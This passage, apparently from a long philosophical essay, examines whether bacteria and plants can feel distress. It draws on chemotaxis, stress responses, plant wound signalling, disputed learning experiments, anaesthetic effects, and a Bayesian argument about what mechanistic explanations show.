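Tjalma and ten Wolde explain that the memory lasts about ten times as long as a run because many gradients are so gentle that the cell has to travel hundreds of body lengths before the concentration changes much. Over a single second, random fluctuations in the cell's own chemistry would hide the difference. A longer comparison makes the signal clearer but relies on older information. With the number of receptors and signalling proteins that *E. coli* seems to have, ten seconds is close to the best compromise for gentle gradients.

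This pathway responds to changes in food concentration, not to how much food there is. *Dynamic response phenotypes and model discrimination in systems and synthetic biology* (2025) reviews measurements in which the same proportional change produced a response of the same size and shape over a more than tenfold range of starting concentrations. A cell close to starvation can therefore respond in the same way as a cell with plenty of food.

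If the signal that makes a bacterium tumble when sugar falls also caused distress, the distress would fade within about a minute of the sugar levelling off, even if the level were too low to live on. Hunger in animals does not fade this way. A bacterium could still feel something through another process, but its tumbling is poor evidence of a feeling that lasts as long as its need for food.

### Swimming towards chemicals it cannot use

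Chemotaxis looks like concern because it usually takes the cell towards what it needs. In 1969 the biochemist Julius Adler reported evidence that chemotaxis does not depend on whether the cell benefits. Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo (2010) list his findings in *A Minimal Model of Metabolism-Based Chemotaxis*. *E. coli* swam towards some chemicals that it could not metabolise, and did not swim towards some that it metabolised extensively. Some mutants did not swim towards certain attractants that they could still use. Cells also kept swimming towards attractants when they already had something else to metabolise. Adler concluded that "extensive metabolism of the attractants is not required, or sufficient, for chemotaxis".

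This suggests that the receptors track a signal that usually goes with food, rather than the cell's viability. Nothing in this pathway would prevent a bacterium from swimming up a gradient of a useless chemical and starving at the top. The cell would still have concern in Jonas's sense, since its existence would depend on its own activity, but its swimming would not respond to how well that activity was going.

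An enactivist could reply that creatures with real needs can be fooled. People enjoy saccharin, which gives them almost no energy, but human eating still has to do with staying alive. A person who lived on saccharin would become hungry and look for something else, because hunger depends on the state of the body as well as on taste. The enactivist has a much better case if a bacterium can likewise detect its own metabolic state and change course accordingly.

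### When metabolism steers

Some bacteria move in response to how well they are producing energy, a behaviour microbiologists call energy taxis. In *Azospirillum brasilense*, chemicals that resemble food but cannot serve as food do not attract the cells. If experimenters block the metabolism of one attractant, the cells stop swimming towards it but still swim towards others. Supplying another usable food removes their attraction to every attractant tested.

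The movement of *E. coli* also depends partly on its metabolism. One of its five kinds of receptor, Aer, monitors the chain of reactions that uses oxygen to extract energy, and oxygen attracts the cell only if the cell can use it. Adler found that glycerol, a food, did not attract the cells, but this evidence is uncertain because Egbert and colleagues cite later experiments in which similar concentrations did.

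Egbert and colleagues asked how little a cell needs to steer by its metabolism. Their simulated cell has one self-sustaining reaction, in which a catalyst turns a raw material and a source of energy into more catalyst and waste. The catalyst breaks down steadily, so the reaction stops without supplies. The cell's chance of tumbling is proportional to the amount of catalyst. It has no receptors and nothing equivalent to CheA or CheY.

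A well-fed cell in this model makes a lot of catalyst and tumbles constantly, so it stays where it is. A poorly fed cell runs more and wanders at random until it reaches a place where its metabolism picks up. This strategy is cruder than that of *E. coli*, which can climb a gradient, but a hundred simulated cells that started evenly spaced over a square still gathered where supplies were richest.

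The model also reproduced effects that experimenters had seen in real bacteria. When a second food was available everywhere, the simulated cells no longer gathered around the first. When a chemical blocked the metabolism of one food, they stopped gathering around it but still gathered around another. They also moved away from a poison that interfered with metabolism, although they could not detect the poison itself.

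In a further experiment, a food on one side of the square attracted only cells that had already picked up a necessary ingredient on the other side. Whether a substance attracted a cell depended on the cell's history and current needs. In the most complicated test, the cells faced two overlapping supplies and a poison, and ended up where the combination best sustained their metabolism, not where either supply was greatest.

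This is close to what enactivists mean by sense-making. The same substance can be good for one cell and worthless to another, and each cell's behaviour reflects the difference. It also means a cell could respond suitably to a poison that neither it nor its ancestors had met, which a receptor for a specific chemical would not allow.

Egbert and colleagues offer the model as a proof of concept, not as the mechanism of any real bacterium. They left out the energy used in swimming, did not test how much the results depend on the values they chose, and kept the supplies constant no matter how much the cells consumed. They also gave each cell a membrane instead of having the reactions build it, so the simulated cell isn't autopoietic in the full sense. They mention some evidence that metabolism can act directly on the motors of a real cell. Fumarate, a product of ordinary metabolism, makes clockwise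 rotation more likely in *E. coli*, and cells without most of the usual signalling proteins can still show something like chemotaxis.

Neither way of steering seems to be enough alone. Egbert (2013), in *Bacterial Chemotaxis*, compared simple simulated versions of the two and found that each failed to prolong survival in some situations, but that a simple switch between them could combine their advantages. *E. coli* and *Rhodobacter sphaeroides* show signs of using both.

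Thompson cites the 2010 model when he describes chemotaxis as behaviour that depends on metabolism and so shows both self-production and adaptivity. That description fits energy taxis well but, given Adler's findings, not much of the chemotaxis in *E. coli*. There is still reasonable evidence that bacteria respond to their own viability, which supports the enactivist claim about concern, but it comes from the processes that register the cell's metabolic state rather than from swimming towards sugar as such.

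### Whether feeling would explain anything

Woodruff (2016), in *Bacteria and the cellular basis of consciousness*, argues that chemotaxis gives no reason to think that bacteria feel. He criticises Reber's theory that all cells are sentient. Reber holds that sentience is real, has effects and is nothing more than biological processes. Woodruff reasons that if this is right, sentience should play a role in bacterial chemotaxis, and biologists should be able to find it by examining the mechanism.

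He then describes the mechanism. One gene codes for the receptors, others code for CheA, CheY and the protein that connects CheA to the receptors, and about thirty build the motor. Biologists know how each part affects the next, from the chemical outside the cell to the direction the flagella turn. Because no step is missing that feeling could supply, he sees no reason to include feeling in the explanation.

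This is a strong reply to Reber's claim that a cell could not find its way without subjective awareness. The worked example above predicts when a cell will run for longer from the concentration, the number of methyl groups and a few constants. But Reber could answer that feeling is the same thing as some of these processes under another description, not an extra step. Woodruff's argument would then show that feeling adds nothing to the explanation, but not that it is absent. The question of whether a complete account of the mechanism can rule out feeling also arises for brains.

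Woodruff also objects that there is no genetic continuity between chemotaxis in bacteria and sensitivity in animals. He contrasts this with the Hox genes, which control the development of body segments in animals as different as flies and humans. If sentience began in bacteria and passed down to animals, he expects to find similar continuity, but the chemotaxis genes are not widely shared.

The argument from a lack of continuity in chemotaxis genes is much less persuasive. A theory that all cells are sentient does not have to locate sentience in chemotaxis, especially since many bacteria cannot swim. Bacteria also have ion channels related to some of those in nerve cells. This shared ancestry doesn't show that bacteria feel, but it means that a lack of continuity in one set of genes proves little.

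### Whether bacteria learn or choose

Reber and his colleagues credit bacteria with memory, decision-making and associative learning. Robinson and colleagues, including Victor Sourjik of a Max Planck institute for microbiology, reply that these descriptions misread the microbiology. They acknowledge that chemotaxis is remarkable. A cell in conflicting gradients will head one way or the other, and cells can put more resources into swimming equipment in conditions where chemotaxis is likely to benefit them.

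But they say that a cell's genes fix the reaction rates and enzyme levels on which these "decisions" depend. The outcome depends on the cell's current state, and cells differ because the amount of each protein they contain varies by chance. Fairly simple equations describe the process, "leaving no place for consciousness or volitional decisions".

Robinson and colleagues say that natural selection, rather than learning, explains why bacteria can seem to anticipate changes. When *E. coli* enters a mammal's gut, it meets warmth and then a shortage of oxygen, and a cell can prepare for low oxygen as soon as it gets warm. Where two conditions regularly occur together, mutations that happen to link the responses to them spread through the population. An individual cell responds to warmth in this way even if it has never been short of oxygen, whereas a dog has to experience the bell and food together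 before it associates them.

They find no convincing evidence of associative learning in any bacterium. A cell's history does affect its behaviour. For example, cells that have grown on a particular sugar later respond to it more strongly. But this need not involve associating two events, because the cells may simply have more of the proteins that deal with that sugar. The methyl groups on the receptors are a memory in the sense of a stored trace, but the trace fades in seconds and does not link one event to another.

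Some of this evidence looks more impressive because of how it is described. *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, a soil bacterium, swims towards GABA, which animals use as a neurotransmitter. Robinson and colleagues explain that plant roots release GABA, which the bacterium uses as one of the signals for finding roots to infect.

If bacteria don't learn, they lack one of the better signs of feeling that biologists use in animals, though an organism might feel without learning. The point about equations would also rule out feeling in animals, because physiologists use equations to describe how a nerve cell fires.

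A different observation counts more heavily against bacterial distress. Robinson and colleagues report that most of a bacterium's sensory pathways work independently, without a shared decision process. Many consist of just two proteins, one that detects a condition and one that changes which genes are active. If so, a food shortage and a rise in acidity may never combine into a single state of things going badly for the cell. Chemotaxis is a partial exception, because its five kinds of receptor share one set of signalling proteins. Metabolism is another, because almost everything that happens to a cell eventually affects it.

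### Starvation, damaged DNA and poison

Stress responses are the bacterial processes that most resemble distress. They last as long as the threat does and can reorganise the whole cell.

When *E. coli* runs short of amino acids, the ribosomes that assemble its proteins stall. The stalled ribosomes activate an enzyme called RelA, which makes ppGpp, a small molecule that biologists call an alarmone. ppGpp acts on the machinery that reads genes, so the cell makes fewer new ribosomes, slows its growth and puts more of its resources into making amino acids and surviving. A shortage of sugar also raises the level of ppGpp, through another enzyme.

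Damage to DNA triggers the SOS response. When damage interrupts the copying of DNA, stretches of single-stranded DNA accumulate, and a protein called RecA binds to them. Bound RecA causes another protein, LexA, to cut itself in two. Intact LexA keeps dozens of genes switched off, so its destruction turns on genes for repair and one that stops the cell from dividing. If the damage persists, the cell produces enzymes that can copy past it but make many errors. Once repair has removed the single-stranded DNA, LexA builds up again and the response ends.

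Bacteria respond to poisons in similar ways. Hydrogen peroxide reacts directly with a protein called OxyR and changes its shape. OxyR then switches on genes for enzymes that break down the peroxide. Other toxins lead the cell to make more of the pumps that expel them.

The terms "alarmone" and "SOS" describe chemical events, though they suggest a frightened creature calling for help. Still, a bacterium with a high level of ppGpp resembles an ill animal, which often eats less, moves less and stops growing, in that the bacterium also limits its growth. The level of ppGpp reflects how short of supplies the cell is, and it affects many processes at once. If a bacterium had anything like a general feeling of being unwell, ppGpp would be a more plausible basis for it than the signal that makes the bacterium tumble.

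Human cells do much the same things, though, without the person noticing. They make less protein when amino acids are scarce, and stop dividing while they repair their DNA. Too much sun damages DNA in the skin hours before it causes pain, which depends on inflammation and nerves. Given Thompson's distinction between a free-living cell and a cell in a larger body, this does not prove that bacteria feel nothing. It does show that such responses can be elaborate, prolonged and vital even when the creature they happen in does not feel them.

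Adler's cells followed a signal that need not benefit them, and some bacteria also have defences that kill the infected cell when a virus gets in. The cell's death stops the virus from multiplying and protects neighbouring cells. This raises a problem for the idea of concern, because an organism whose every activity aimed at its own continuation would not destroy itself in this way. Natural selection favours such a mechanism because the neighbours are usually close relatives that carry the same genes.

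An enactivist can accept that some cells kill themselves, because the claim that a cell is directed towards its own continuation is mainly about metabolism, and a cell that kills itself has maintained itself until then. But it would be a mistake to treat every evolved response as an expression of the individual's concern, because some responses help its relatives while harming the individual.

### Whether a dormant spore is precarious

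Some bacteria respond more drastically to starvation. The soil bacterium *Bacillus subtilis*, unlike *E. coli*, can form a spore. As food runs out, enzymes pass phosphate groups along a chain of proteins to one called Spo0A, by the same kind of chemistry that links CheA to CheY. When enough Spo0A carries phosphate, the cell divides into a large and a small compartment. The large one engulfs the small one, builds protective layers around it, and after several hours bursts and dies, releasing the spore.

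The death of the larger compartment is another case in which a response to starvation preserves only part of what was starving. One could say the original cell survives as the spore, or that it died and left a descendant. The theory of autopoiesis was meant to describe how an individual maintains itself, and it gives no clear way to choose between these descriptions when an individual divides and one part dies so that the other can survive.

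The spore has a dry core, with its DNA packed in protective proteins. Biologists detect little or no metabolism in it. It can survive heat, radiation and chemicals that would quickly kill a growing cell, and can last for decades at least. When receptors in its inner membrane detect suitable nutrients, the spore takes up water and restarts its metabolism within minutes.

A precarious system has processes that would run down without the network they belong to, but in a fully dormant spore those processes have already stopped. The spore persists, as a rock does, because its materials are stable rather than because it keeps rebuilding them. It is therefore not precarious while dormant, though the cell that made it was and the cell that grows from it will be.

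A spore's DNA slowly accumulates damage, which the spore can repair only after it wakes, so a spore that waits too long will never grow again. This slow decay makes the spore perishable, like a rock that wears away, but not precarious, because precariousness requires an activity that counteracts the decay. If some spores do retain a faint metabolism that maintains them, those spores would be slightly precarious.

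Dormant spores can also respond to their surroundings. In *B. subtilis*, a brief pulse of nutrients may be too weak to wake a spore, but it lets some of the spore's stored potassium escape. After several pulses, this loss can bring the spore to the point of waking. The parent cell built up the potassium store that makes this response possible. Because the spore responds differently to food and to its absence, it evaluates in a minimal sense, even though it is not maintaining itself at the time.

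A dormant spore is not precarious, so if it feels nothing, that does not refute the claim that precariousness is enough for distress. An unfeeling spore is harder to reconcile with the view of Reber and his colleagues that all living things are conscious. They could deny that a dormant spore is alive, or say that it still feels while its chemistry is at a standstill. They could also treat sentience as a capacity that the spore keeps while dormant, as a person under general anaesthetic keeps the capacity to feel pain. But calling the spore sentient would then mean only that it can turn back into a cell that feels, and the evidence for feeling would again have to come from the growing cell.

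## What experiments on injury, learning and anaesthesia in plants show

Most of a bacterium's sensory pathways work separately, so a threat may never produce one overall state of the cell. Wounding a plant has effects far from the injury, which biologists can trace from leaf to leaf. This makes plants better candidates than bacteria for something like pain. People who think plants feel also cite experiments in which plants seem to learn, and the fact that anaesthetics stop plants from moving.

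### How a wound in one leaf affects another

Much of what biologists know about wound signals comes from thale cress (*Arabidopsis thaliana*), a small weed whose leaves grow in a flat rosette. Researchers number the leaves in order of appearance. In 2013 Seyed Mousavi, Edward Farmer and colleagues attached electrodes to the leaves and wounded the tip of leaf 8. The surface voltage changed within seconds. According to *Wounding in the plant tissue*, the change moved towards the centre of the rosette and then appeared, with the same size and duration, in leaves 5, 11, 13 and 16, but not in the others.

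The leaves that the signal reached made more jasmonate, a hormone that switches on defences such as proteins that disrupt an insect's digestion. In all, 313 genes became more active in the wounded leaf and elsewhere. Mousavi and colleagues also passed a current into unwounded leaves, and jasmonate built up there too. The electrical change therefore helps to cause the defence.

The signal depends on proteins called glutamate-receptor-like channels, or GLRs. They are related to the animal receptors that respond to glutamate, which nerve cells release to excite their neighbours. *Breaking Bad News*, a review of wound responses, reports that in plants lacking two of these channels, GLR3.3 and GLR3.6, the wounded leaf has its usual electrical signal, but the signal does not spread to neighbouring leaves. In plants lacking a third channel, GLR3.5, the signal reaches leaves that it normally misses.

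In 2018 Masatsugu Toyota, Simon Gilroy and colleagues made the process visible. They used plants with a protein that glows when the level of calcium in a cell rises. After a caterpillar bit a leaf, the glow spread along the veins and reached distant leaves within a few minutes. Glutamate applied to a leaf set off a similar wave without a bite. Together, these experiments suggest the following sequence:

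1. The caterpillar breaks open cells, and glutamate escapes into the fluid between them. Its concentration there rises by about 50 millimoles per litre within minutes.
2. Glutamate opens GLR channels in nearby cells.
3. The voltage across the cells' membranes changes, and calcium then rises inside them. *Merging Signaling with Structure*, a review of these channels, confirms that the voltage changes first.
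4. Both changes spread through the veins to certain other leaves.
5. Those leaves make jasmonate and begin to defend themselves, although the caterpillar has not touched them.

Roots have a similar system. *MCA1 mechanosensitive channels enable fast communication of wound signals between lateral roots* (2026) reports that applying glutamate to one side root changed the voltage in a cell of another, and that this change was much smaller in plants without GLR3.3 and GLR3.6.

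Substances other than glutamate are also involved in wound signalling. In 1916 the Italian botanist Ubaldo Ricca cut through a *Mimosa* stem and joined the pieces with a tube of water. A wound on one side still made leaves fold on the other, so something in the water must have carried the signal. Biologists now call such substances Ricca's factors. In 2023 Farmer's group identified two of them in thale cress, a pair of enzymes that break down the plant's mustard-oil compounds. Signals from caterpillar bites were much weaker in plants without the enzymes, and feeding one of the enzymes into a plant's water vessels was enough to set off voltage and calcium changes.

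*Osmoelectric siphon models for signal and water dispersal in wounded plants* proposes how such chemicals could travel from a wound and change the voltage of the cells they reach. If this is right, the wound signal is partly the contents of broken cells spreading through the plant's vascular system. The signal would be no less useful to the plant, but it would differ from a nerve impulse, which regenerates itself along a fibre and need not carry any substance from the injury.

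### What pain has that a wounded plant lacks

Hardly anyone now disputes that these signals exist. According to the 2026 review *Plant Behaviour, Adaptive Plasticity and Evolution*, the remaining dispute is whether to call them cognition or sophisticated physiology. Whether a plant feels anything when the signals spread is another question, best approached by asking what turns an injury into pain in animals.

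*Anesthetics and plants* (Draguhn, Mallatt and Robinson, 2020) relies on the distinction between nociception and pain. Nociception is the detection of harmful heat, pressure or chemicals, and in mammals it begins in specialised nerve endings called nociceptors. Pain arises only when their signals reach a network of brain regions. Some of these regions contribute mainly to where the pain seems to be and others to how unpleasant it is. A person can feel pain without finding it unpleasant, or suffer without being able to locate the pain. Pain can also occur without an injury.

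These cases show that even in humans the unpleasantness of pain involves more than detecting damage. Plants clearly detect damage, but Draguhn and colleagues say that they have no nociceptive cells and no known system that integrates damage signals as a brain does. Plants do have channels that respond to acidity or mechanical force, as some channels in nociceptors do, but such channels also have many functions unrelated to pain. Glutamate does too, and in plants it affects seed germination, root growth and pollen.

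Mallatt and colleagues compare wound signals in plants with signals in pain fibres. A plant's wound signal travels about a millimetre a second, while the slowest pain fibres in humans conduct at half a metre to two metres a second. The plant signal can last more than five minutes, and another cannot follow for ten minutes or longer. The signal also fades with distance and varies in size. A pain fibre can fire many times a second, and it fires faster when the stimulus is stronger.

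The slowness proves little, because a slow organism might have slow feelings. The botanist Peter Nick points out in *Sensitive or sentient* (2021) that plants live on a different time scale from animals and respond mostly by growing. The signal's limited capacity is better evidence against feeling, since it makes anything like a detailed, changing pain unlikely. It does not exclude a vague feeling that something is wrong, which might need very little information. The lack of a centre of integration would exclude such a feeling only if the criteria that researchers draw from brains also apply to organisms without brains.

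Behaviour is another source of evidence. For invertebrates such as crabs and octopuses, Draguhn and colleagues ask whether the animals learn to avoid a place where something hurt them, guard their wounds or take painkillers when they can. They say nobody has shown that plants learn to avoid a place in this way. Plants could be tested for this even though they are rooted, because a growing root could turn away from a patch of soil where it had been harmed, even after the source of harm was gone.

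František Baluška has argued that plants make painkillers for themselves. Plants under stress produce ethylene and divinyl ether, which can anaesthetise animals. Draguhn and colleagues think the idea may deserve investigation but doubt it, because ethylene is a hormone that also regulates growth and ageing in unstressed plants, and divinyl ether helps plants resist disease. Morphine is an even less likely candidate because, as Robinson and colleagues explain, poppies store it in special vessels that release it when an animal breaks them.

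Nick mentions methyl salicylate, which plants produce and which counteracts jasmonate, so it can suppress a plant's response to wounding. It is the nearest thing in a plant to a natural painkiller, but only because it dampens a defence. Animals also have hormones that calm an immune response without easing pain. Showing that methyl salicylate relieves distress would require a sign of distress in plants apart from the defence itself.

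### Why the sounds of stressed plants are not cries

Nick begins his article with Roald Dahl's story "The Sound Machine", in which a man builds a device for listening to plants and hears roses shriek as his neighbour prunes them. In 2023 Itzhak Khait, Lilach Hadany and colleagues reported that stressed plants make sounds. Using microphones about ten centimetres from tomato and tobacco plants, they recorded short clicks too high for people to hear. Tomato plants that lacked water made about 35 clicks an hour and tobacco plants about 11. Tomato plants with cut stems made about 25 an hour and tobacco plants about 15. Undisturbed plants made fewer than one an hour.

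A computer program could learn to tell from the clicks, with moderate accuracy, whether a plant was dry or cut. Cavitation in the vessels that carry water up the stem probably causes the clicks, which newspapers often described as screams. The water is under tension, and when a plant dries out or someone cuts it, air bubbles form and expand suddenly. Pieces of wood make similar ultrasonic clicks as they dry.

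An animal, unlike a clicking plant, makes its cry with muscles controlled by a nervous system, often because its ancestors benefited when others heard them. Nobody has shown that plants click for the benefit of a listener. If a moth avoided laying eggs on plants that clicked, it would be using the sound as a hiker uses smoke to detect a fire. Even if plants had evolved to click, the clicks would be signals like the volatile compounds that plants release when insects attack them, and would be equally weak evidence of feeling.

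### Sensitive plants that stop folding

Experiments on learning are supposed to show something more flexible than a fixed response to damage. The best known began with *Mimosa pudica*, the sensitive plant, which folds its leaves when touched or shaken. In *Experience teaches plants to learn faster and forget slower* (Gagliano, Renton and colleagues, 2014), researchers repeatedly dropped potted plants about fifteen centimetres onto a soft surface. The falls did no harm, and the leaves folded at first but stayed open after repeated drops.

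This looks like habituation, in which an organism stops responding to a repeated stimulus that turns out not to matter. The leaves might instead have been tired, so the researchers shook plants that no longer responded to falling, and the leaves folded. The change also lasted about a month, far longer than fatigue should. Plants in dim light habituated faster and for longer. Folded leaves catch less light, so a plant with little light has more to lose by folding for no reason.

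A shake could be a stronger stimulus than a drop, so this test doesn't completely rule out reduced sensitivity in the cells that move the leaf. The month-long effect is harder to explain that way, though months of repeated falls could presumably alter a plant's growth without anything we would call memory, and so might a day of them. Neither explanation would be strong evidence about feeling, because single cells can habituate and a habituated animal often notices a stimulus less.

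### Peas, a fan and a light

Associative learning would be more impressive than habituation, because it links one event to another. Gagliano, Vyazovskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Learning by Association in Plants*, adapted Pavlov's experiment with dogs for pea seedlings. Peas grow towards blue light, so the light replaced the food, and a small fan replaced the bell.

Forty-five seedlings each grew in the dark inside a Y-shaped tube and had three training sessions a day for three days. In each session, a fan blew for an hour before a light came on, and the fan stopped half an hour later. The fan and light were always in the same arm for some seedlings and always in opposite arms for others. The researchers varied which arm had the light, so only the fan indicated where the light would appear.

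On the fourth day the seedlings reached the fork. The 19 control plants had neither fan nor light, and all grew into the arm where the light had last shone. The remaining 26 had only the fan, placed so that it predicted light in the other arm. In the same-arm group 62% grew towards the fan, and in the opposite-arm group 69% grew away from it, so 17 of the 26 grew into the arm where the fan predicted light.

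The 17 to 9 split is striking only when compared with the controls, since 26 coin tosses would split at least that unevenly about one time in six. The experiment shows that the fan stopped seedlings from following the last light. It is weaker evidence that they had learned what the fan signalled, because a fan that disturbed their growth could also have sent them into either arm at random.

In *Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants*, Markel (2020) repeated the experiment with more plants. An observer who did not know how each plant had been trained scored the results. The p-values below are the probabilities of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the fan had no effect.

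| Comparison | Gagliano and colleagues | Markel |
|---|---|---|
| Fan and light in the same arm, against controls | 13 and 10 plants, p = 0.0027 | 61 and 60 plants, p = 0.335 |
| Fan and light in opposite arms, against controls | 13 and 9 plants, p = 0.0017 | 42 and 40 plants, p = 0.387 |
| Controls that followed the last light | All | Slightly more than half |

Markel found no sign of learning, but his controls also behaved differently. Gagliano, Vyazovskiy and colleagues (2020) replied in *Comment on 'Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants'* that such an experiment cannot work unless the light reliably attracts the plants, just as Pavlov needed food that made dogs salivate. They suspected that stray light from neighbouring tubes had interfered with the responses of Markel's seedlings, which stood closer together in a smaller chamber.

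In *Response to comment on 'Lack of evidence for associative learning'* (2020), Markel accepts that the weak response to light made learning harder to detect. But he thinks the original result is the surprising one, because every control plant grew toward an hour of light that came after light from the other side. Other experimenters usually shine light from one side for three hours or more. He also compared images of the two chambers and concluded that different cameras accounted for most of the apparent difference in brightness.

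Markel's experiment was a poor test of whether peas can learn under the right conditions, but it casts doubt on whether the published conditions are right. About 40% of his plants grew too fast or too slowly to be included, so the method is fragile.

Researchers have not resolved the matter since. Members of Paco Calvo's MINT Lab in Murcia tried to replicate the experiment, and *A case study of learning in plants*, which they wrote with collaborators, lists 11 problems to solve first, from germinating the seeds to designing the apparatus. In August 2026, *Learning by Association in Plants*, an entry in FORRT's atlas of replication studies, listed only Markel's attempt and recorded it as a failure. Yet *Vegetal memory through the lens of transcriptomic changes*, a 2024 review, still presents the pea result as a demonstration.

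Vishton and Bartosh (2025), in *Can Mimosa pudica Plants Enumerate Light Exposure Events?*, gave *Mimosa* plants a repeating cycle of two days with light and one without. Over about 15 days, the plants came to move more in the dark hours before light was due, and less before the dark day. When the researchers shortened each day to 20 hours, the pattern carried over at once, which is hard to explain by a simple 72-hour clock. They suggest that the plants may register the number of light periods, but say that others need to repeat the work with more controls. A substance that builds up in the light and runs down in the dark might produce much the same pattern.

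Successful conditioning in plants would still be weak evidence of feeling. A rat's isolated spinal cord can learn to keep a leg raised, and it can also be conditioned. Mallatt and colleagues describe an experiment that paired a mild leg shock with a tail shock that dulled the tail's reflex to heat. Eventually the leg shock alone dulled the reflex. If the cord feels nothing, a pea could learn to respond to a fan without feeling anything. Markel also says that learning doesn't imply consciousness.

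In *Experiment Rather Than Define*, the philosopher Chauncey Maher argues that definitions cannot settle whether plants are conscious, and that researchers should apply the concept to plants and see how well it works. This is good advice for studying learning, where experiments can distinguish between rival hypotheses. It is harder to follow when studying feeling, until someone says what a plant that feels would do differently from one that only learns.

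### What ether does to plants

Anaesthetics seem to offer a more direct test, because they remove feeling in humans. In 1878 the French physiologist Claude Bernard described their effects on plants and concluded that plants and animals share something that anaesthetics disrupt. In 2018 Ken Yokawa, Baluška and colleagues exposed several species to ether and other anaesthetics. *Mimosa* leaves stopped folding, pea tendrils stopped moving, and Venus flytraps and sundews no longer responded to touch. The electrical spikes that normally close the flytrap disappeared. The plants recovered once the ether was gone.

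Jana Jakšová and colleagues tested wound signals in 2021 by burning a leaf of thale cress under ether. The voltage and calcium changes no longer spread to neighbouring leaves, which made no extra jasmonate. Calcium still rose in the burned leaf, and that leaf still made jasmonate. Adding glutamate, which normally starts a calcium wave, did not start one. Ether therefore had much the same effect as removing the channels GLR3.3 and GLR3.6, which suggests that it blocks them or disturbs the membrane around them.

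Baluška, Reber and others take such results as support for sentience in plants. Robinson and colleagues report that Reber's group asks why a species that feels no pain would be sensitive to compounds that block pain. Draguhn and colleagues answer that anaesthetics affect nearly all cells, because they alter ion channels, membranes and the cell's internal scaffolding. Their effect on consciousness is more specific, and comes from disrupting the coordinated activity of many neurons in a brain. A plant can undergo the general effects without being conscious, just as a plant's reaction to an antidepressant would not show that it had been depressed.

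This reply is convincing, but Draguhn and colleagues go too far when they say that blocking such basic machinery inevitably shuts down the cell. Jakšová's burned leaves kept making jasmonate under ether, so ether's effect on wound signals looks fairly selective. This does not support the case for plant pain, because it points to particular channels whose role biologists can describe without mentioning feeling.

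The inference also depends on treating lost movement as a sign of lost feeling. Curare, a muscle relaxant, leaves a patient unable to move but still able to feel. Anaesthetics also delay seed germination. We would expect a plant to stop moving under ether whether or not plants feel, so the experiments give us little reason to favour either view.

### Who would feel the wound

If a wounded plant felt something, the feeling would have to belong to some individual, and it is not obvious that a plant is one. Nick asks whether a plant has a body in the sense an animal does, or is more like a collective of fairly independent cells. Plants grow by adding modules, such as a length of stem with a leaf and a bud. They can lose many modules without dying, and a willow twig pushed into damp soil can become another tree.

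There is nonetheless a good case that a whole plant is precarious. Its roots need sugar from the leaves, and its leaves need water from the roots. If someone separates them, both normally run down, even if the soil, air and light stay the same. The parts also regulate each other. The growing tip of a shoot releases a hormone that holds back the side buds, which start to grow when a gardener cuts off the tip. Enactivists have traced the unity of a many-celled organism to its neurons, and this mutual dependence gives them a way to explain the unity of a plant, which has no neurons.

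Neither the ability to replace parts nor the ability to divide counts against this. Jonas thought an organism does not depend on any particular atoms but always needs some, and the same is true of a plant and its leaves. A bacterium is one individual until it splits in two, and a flatworm, which has a brain, can regrow from a fragment.

The lack of clear boundaries is a more serious problem. A wound in leaf 8 affects only four other leaves, and Mallatt and colleagues say that wound signals cannot travel from one end of a plant to the other. A strawberry plant sends out runners that root and form new plants. The old and new plants share water and sugar until the runner withers, so there may be no exact moment at which one precarious system becomes two. A gradual split is tolerable for precariousness, which can come in degrees, but it is much harder to understand how one subject of feeling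 could gradually become two.

Some defenders of plant consciousness accept that plants have no centre and compare them to a swarm of social insects, whose collective behaviour no single insect controls. Mallatt and colleagues doubt that a swarm's intelligence has anything to do with an individual's consciousness. The comparison would at best explain how a plant can act as a unit without a brain. An ant colony can also act as a unit, but it does not follow that the colony feels anything when some of its ants die.

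The answer matters for the claim that a threat to a precarious organism is enough for distress. A caterpillar threatens the cells it is about to eat but may barely threaten the plant. In autumn, a maple withdraws nutrients from its leaves, seals them off and drops them, which helps it survive the winter. If every threatened living system feels distress, the tree may be doing well while billions of its leaf cells are in distress, and nobody looking at the maple could tell whether to count the condition of the tree or of its cells.

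## Whether an explanation without feeling shows that feeling is absent

Many plant scientists would say that neither the maple nor its leaf cells are in distress in autumn. Hormones and enzymes explain why the leaves fall, without any reference to feeling. Woodruff reasons the same way about the swimming bacterium. Bennett (2023), in *Cognition is not evidence of sentience*, argues that the way plants combine and respond to information may count as cognition, but that we don't have to suppose plants feel in order to understand their behaviour.

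Spelled out, the inference is:

1. Mechanisms account for everything that bacteria and plants do.
2. No explanation of what they do therefore needs to mention feeling.
3. We should not believe in something that no explanation needs.
4. So we should not believe that bacteria and plants feel.

The claim about mechanisms is close to true of chemotaxis in *E. coli*. For plants it is partly a prediction, since nobody knows, for example, how a *Mimosa* could remain unresponsive to harmless falls for a month. But biologists have good reason to expect a mechanism there too, so we can grant the claim.

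The conclusion may mean either that we should withhold the belief that bacteria feel or that we should believe they feel nothing. The argument supports the first claim much better than the second.

### When absence of evidence counts

Failing to find something is evidence that it is absent only if the search would probably have found it. *The Edge of Sentience* (Birch, 2024) opens with a case in which people forgot this. At 26, Kate Bainbridge had an inflammation of the brain and spinal cord that left her unresponsive for about five months. The people treating her presumed that she was unconscious and did not explain her feeding tube to her. When she could communicate again, she described how frightening and painful it had been to have a suction tube put in her mouth. They had no evidence that she felt anything because she had been unable to give them any.

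Bainbridge's doctors knew that a human brain can produce pain, and nobody knows this about a bacterium, so the two cases call for very different starting points. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, separates the starting point from what the evidence adds. Let F stand for "the bacterium feels" and E for "biologists find a complete mechanism for its behaviour". Then:

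odds of F after E = odds of F before E × P(E if F) / P(E if not F)

Suppose someone initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the bacterium feels. If feeling consists of physical processes wherever it occurs, biologists should find a complete mechanism whether or not the bacterium feels. Finding one is equally probable in both cases, so the chance stays at 10%.

Someone who expects feeling to show up as a gap in the chemistry might put the chance that biologists find a complete mechanism at 20% if the bacterium feels and 90% if it doesn't. If that person starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that the bacterium feels, finding the mechanism lowers it to about 2.4%. So a complete mechanism is strong evidence against feeling only for people who thought feeling did something that chemistry could not do.

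Reber identifies sentience with biological processes, so he does not expect a mechanistic explanation of a cell's behavior to leave a gap that feeling must fill. A complete mechanism therefore undermines only his claim that a cell could not find its way without feeling.

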